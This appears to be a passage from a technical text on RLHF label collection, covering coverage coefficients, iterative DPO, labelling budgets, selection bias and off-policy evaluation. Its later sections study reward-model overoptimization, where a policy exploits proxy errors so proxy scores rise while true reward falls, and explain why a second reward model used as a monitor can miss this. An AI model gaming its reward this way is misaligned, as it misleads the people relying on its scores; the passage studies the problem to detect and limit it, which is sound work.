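If half of the labelled responses come from the current policy and half from the reference model, no response can be more than twice as likely under the current policy as in the labelled data. The policy's coverage coefficient, measured against this mixture, is therefore at most 2, even if C(π) was ten million. The coefficient of any comparator policy at most doubles, because half of the data still comes from the reference model. But step 5 produces a different policy, which may exploit different errors, so one round may not be enough.

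Kim and colleagues analyse an iterative version of DPO in which each round's pairs come entirely from the current policy. Their main finding, which they call the coverage improvement principle, is that a large enough batch brings the next policy closer to the target, so its responses cover the target better and the next batch is more informative. Let C be the worst coverage coefficient within the region searched, R the radius of that region, and ε the allowed error in the policy's parameters. Sampling only from the reference model then requires at least C/ε² labels, while the iterative method needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε). For C = 20,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 2 million labels with the reference model and about 80,000 with the iterative method, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

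The early rounds still need about C labels each, because at that point the policy rarely generates the responses that matter. The analysis also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that a few known features determine the reward. The target is the best policy under a KL penalty, not the policy with the highest true reward.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested the choices in steps 4 and 5 over four rounds, collecting labels on 1,000 instructions in each. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models used in training had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels in place of people. Pooling the labels from every round worked best, but it also gave the final reward model four times as many labels as a single round provided. When each reward model was trained on only the latest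 round's labels, the last one had no more data than the first, yet the final policy was much better. This suggests that the source of the responses matters as well as the number of labels.

Restarting from the reference model was the safest choice. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing from the previous round's policy, but a policy that had overoptimized early could not recover, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

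### Regret while labels are still arriving

A team that is still collecting labels can try responses that a pessimistic rule would avoid. Suppose one response averages 0.60 over 1,000 labels and another averages 0.75 over 4 labels. A pessimistic rule picks the first because it is better tested. If more labels are coming, the team should instead label the second response again, since new labels will soon correct any mistake in its average. Ranking responses by an upper bound instead of a lower one is called optimism.

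*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) combines optimism and pessimism in one objective. It fits the reward to the labels and adds or subtracts a multiple of the highest penalized value any policy can achieve under that reward. Adding it encourages exploration by favouring rewards under which some policy can achieve a high value, and subtracting it gives pessimism. In practice, the objective becomes DPO's loss plus a term that pushes the policy away from a fixed set of responses during online training, or toward them when the data are fixed. The method's main attraction for neural networks is that it needs no explicit margin of error.

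Two papers from 2026 extend online regret bounds beyond the KL penalty. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) covers a family of penalties that includes KL and the combined chi-squared and KL penalty, but not chi-squared alone. Its optimistic algorithm has total regret of order log T after T rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to 20,000 therefore adds about 8% to total regret, compared with 41% if regret grew as √T. A second algorithm explores where the policy is most sensitive to reward errors, and its final policy has regret of order 1/T.

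Both results measure regret in penalized value, so they do not bound the loss in true reward. They assume the Bradley-Terry model, a reference model that gives every response some positive probability, and a finite class of reward models that contains the true one. The optimistic bound contains a factor of 1/β and the logarithm of the number of reward models, and that logarithm is in the billions for a large network. In simulations with 10 actions and 25 features, simply following the fitted reward did nearly as well as the two new algorithms.

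*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that a reward explains the labels and allows preferences to form cycles. Regret still grows only like (log T)² for any penalty with enough curvature, if the available responses vary in every feature. But the bound contains the fourth power of the number of features, which is about 3 × 10^14 for 4,096 features. The alternative √T bound is also not useful until T reaches a similar size.

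### Choosing overlap in advance

Before the job-training experiment began, researchers decided that two thirds of applicants would be eligible, so overlap held for any rule proposed later. Iterative labelling is weaker here because it covers only the policies that training has already produced.

A team cannot give every possible text a fixed minimum probability, but it can do so for a few features. For example, it can toss a coin for each prompt to decide whether to ask the model for a short or a long answer. Each length then has a probability of about one half for every kind of prompt, and length is no longer correlated with the difficulty of the question or the quality of the model. The instruction may also change the content, so this randomizes the requested length, not length alone.

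The theory of optimal design extends the idea to many features. In a linear model with d features, some sampling distribution keeps the variance of every prediction at or below d/n times the noise variance. Kim and colleagues adapt this result to preferences. They draw half of each batch from such a design and half from the current policy, and prove that two rounds are then enough, no matter how poorly the reference model covers the target. With 10 features, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, each round needs roughly 25,000 labels, ignoring constants. However, computing the design requires going through every prompt and every possible response. A team could compute it over a pool of sampled responses instead, but it would then cover only those responses.

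No realistic design can determine every parameter of a large reward model. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error in the parameters of a nonlinear reward model, provided that the labelled pairs are informative about every direction in parameter space. Each pair is informative about only one direction, so there must be at least as many pairs as parameters. The reward model used for Rufus-Air has 8 billion parameters and 26 million pairs, so it fails this condition by a factor of about 300.

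### Spending a fixed labelling budget

Which pairs are labeled can matter more than how many, because some pairs provide almost no information. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, give the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." is useless, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" reveals something about the reward.

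Their algorithm looks for these useful pairs automatically. For each prompt, it samples 16 responses from the current policy and uses 100 small networks attached to one reward model to predict the outcome of every possible comparison between them. It then requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most. It updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same win rate as 200,000 labels on responses from the starting model.

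A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro generated all of these labels exactly according to the Bradley-Terry model. Real labellers are less consistent and their choices may not follow a logistic link, so the gain could be smaller in practice. Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain at a million labels, but the projection extrapolates the fitted curve for ordinary RLHF from 200,000 labels to a billion.

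Suppose a team can collect 20,000 comparisons. About 2,400 should go to a final test, for reasons the next calculations show. The other 17,600 could go into three rounds of training, since Wolf and colleagues found that gains levelled off after about three. Kim and colleagues' analysis supports large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters. A reasonable split might therefore be 7,000, 3,000 and 7,600, though nobody has shown that this is best for language models.

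Prompts are cheap compared with labels, so labelling many prompts once is usually better than labelling a few prompts repeatedly. Suppose a policy's chance of winning averages about one half across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 2,400 labels, the 95% margin of error for the average is 2 percentage points if each label goes to a different prompt, and 3.1 points if 480 prompts get five labels each. Repeated labels on a small sample are still useful for measuring how often labellers disagree.

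### When earlier labels decide later ones

The econometric theorems assume independent draws, and adaptive labelling breaks that assumption. Suppose a team labels a response 0 for bad or 1 for good, and labels it again only if the first label is good. If the response's true average is 0.5, the observed average is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, which gives a mean of 0.375. The mean is too low because a second label can correct a good first label but never a bad one.

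The team can correct this with random sampling if it plans ahead. If it also relabels a random 20% of the responses with a bad first label and gives those second labels a weight of 5, the weighted average of the second labels is unbiased. This is the same propensity-score weighting as in the job-training analysis, and here too it fails if any response has no chance of being relabeled.

Labels chosen for their informativeness also make the reward model look less accurate than it is on ordinary pairs, because they come from pairs the model is uncertain about. A team that wants to measure how well the model works should keep a separate random sample of pairs.

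Training can also become unstable. Asghari and colleagues found that existing online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, even though new labels kept arriving. Lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse but gave a worse policy. They instead added a small positive constant to the training signal, which makes every sampled response slightly more likely than it would otherwise be. This worked in their experiments, but they give no theory of why.

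### The highest estimate is too high

Suppose that each policy's estimated value is unbiased and the team picks the policy with the highest estimate, π̂. Its estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the best policy π*, which on average equals V(π*). So

E[ V̂(π̂) ] ≥ V(π*) ≥ V(π̂)

The estimate for the chosen policy is therefore too high on average, even compared with the true value of the best available policy. If 100 policies are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.02, the highest estimate will be about 0.05 too high on average. With 10 policies it will be about 0.03 too high, and with 10,000 about 0.08. The bias is smaller when policies share errors, as neighbouring checkpoints do when they give similar responses, but training searches far more than 10,000 policies.

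Choosing a policy with one set of data and testing it with another removes the bias from that choice. For ordinary RLHF, Asghari and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 160 batches, chose among them using 1,000 prompts, and reported the win rate on 1,000 others. This split would not reveal an error in the simulated labeller, which supplied both the training labels and the test results.

For a win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error from n fresh comparisons is 1.96 × 0.5/√n. A margin of 4 percentage points takes about 600 comparisons, 2 points takes 2,400, and 1 point takes 9,600. The prompts should resemble those in deployment, and the labellers should see the responses in random order. If the team changes the policy in response to the result, it needs new comparisons for the next test.

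A win rate is a poor measure of rare failures. If none of the 2,400 responses is harmful, the true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as 0.12%. At that rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day would produce more than 1,000 harmful responses daily. A team worried about such failures should search for them separately, with prompts meant to provoke them.

### When old labels can stand in for new ones

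Weighting old labels by probability ratios can replace a fresh test if the policy has changed little. With a coverage coefficient of 4, for example, 10,000 old labels have an effective sample size of about 2,500. The team must know the sampling probabilities and must not have used these labels to build the reward model or choose the policy. It should first check the new policy's coverage profile.

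These conditions usually fail when a team wants to compare different models. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses similarity of meaning instead of probability ratios. It converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives an old labelled response more weight if many of the new model's responses lie close to it. It then scores the new responses with automated judges and uses the weighted old labels to correct the judges' errors. This has the form of a doubly robust estimate.

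The table gives the average error in a model's estimated win rate when a combination of small language models acted as the judge. The two GPT columns use Chatbot Arena data and the Claude column uses RewardBench 2.

| Estimate | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels, weighted by estimated ratios | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Doubly robust, with estimated ratios | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
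| Judges, corrected by unweighted old labels | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as the only judge | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 |

OTROPE had the smallest error in every column, but only its result for GPT-3.5 Turbo was as accurate as a substantial test with fresh labels, equivalent to about 1,600 comparisons. About 66 fresh comparisons would give an average error of 0.049, and 15 would give 0.103. The researchers also had to estimate the ratios because they had no access to the models' probabilities, so the table does not show how well weighting works for a developer who knows them.

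The theory also suggests using old labels only to discard weak candidates and collecting new ones for a release decision. Xiang and colleagues assume that a judge's error changes smoothly with the embedding, so that responses with similar meanings have similar errors. This can fail if an optimizer finds a style that fools the judge without changing the embedding much. The paper's error bound also shrinks slowly with the number of labels n, at a rate of n^(−1/k) if the embeddings vary in k dimensions. For k = 10 and n = 10,000, n^(−1/k) is still about 0.4.

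### Overoptimization curves

The standard way to study overoptimization comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, and optimized a policy against a proxy. Because the gold model could score any response, they could plot the true reward of the experiment throughout training. They measured the distance from the starting policy as d = √KL and found that these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

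Best-of-N sampling: d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The square root is a natural scale because shifting a normally distributed score up by t standard deviations produces a KL divergence of t²/2 nats. In both formulas, a sets the early gain and b sets how soon the curve turns down. For best-of-N with a = 1 and b = 0.2, gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, or about 6 nats, and the gain is back to zero by 25 nats. Larger proxies and more labels delayed the fall, while policy size hardly affected the shape of the curve.

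These formulas describe a single round of training with fixed labels. Wolf and colleagues used the same design to measure the effect of collecting new labels between rounds. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a distance of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance when training restarted from the reference model, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was much narrower. Some overoptimization remained with every method they tested.

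They also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because an average can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses. The difference between the two distributions grew again at large KL divergences in every round, and fastest in the first.

The collapse that Asghari and colleagues found in 2026 shows that frequent labelling does not guarantee steady improvement either. The collapse may not be overoptimization in the strict sense, because they do not report whether the reward model's score kept rising as the win rate fell. Both studies also treat a learned reward model, called the gold model, as the truth. This means they can show a policy exploiting the difference between two models, but not an error that the gold model shares with the people whose labels trained it.

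### Why a second reward model can miss the fall

A team without a gold model might train a second reward model and monitor its score for problems. If both models learn from the same labels, the data processing inequality applies again, so the second score adds no new information about true reward. Like the members of an ensemble, the second model can reveal errors from random initialization, but seldom errors from the shared labels.

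For example, suppose training raises the first model's score by 1.0 while true reward falls by 0.2. The first model's error has then grown by 1.2. If the second model's errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.8 with the first's, its error grows by about 0.96 and its score rises by 0.76. The team sees both scores rise even though the policy has become worse. The second score would fall only if the correlation were below 0.17.

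Training the models on different responses should help, but the evidence from Wolf and colleagues is mixed. They averaged reward models from successive rounds, each trained on a different policy's responses. With 70 million parameters, the average did no better than the latest model alone. With 160 million, it performed nearly as well as a single model trained on all the labels.

New human comparisons of the policy's own responses are more reliable, and comparing checkpoints directly with each other works best. Suppose an earlier checkpoint beats the reference model 60% of the time and a later one 57%. If the team spends 1,200 comparisons on each, the margin of error for the difference is 3.9 percentage points, too wide to detect the 3-point drop. If the team compares the two checkpoints directly, the earlier one should win about 53% of the time, and the same 2,400 comparisons would measure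 that rate to within 2 points.
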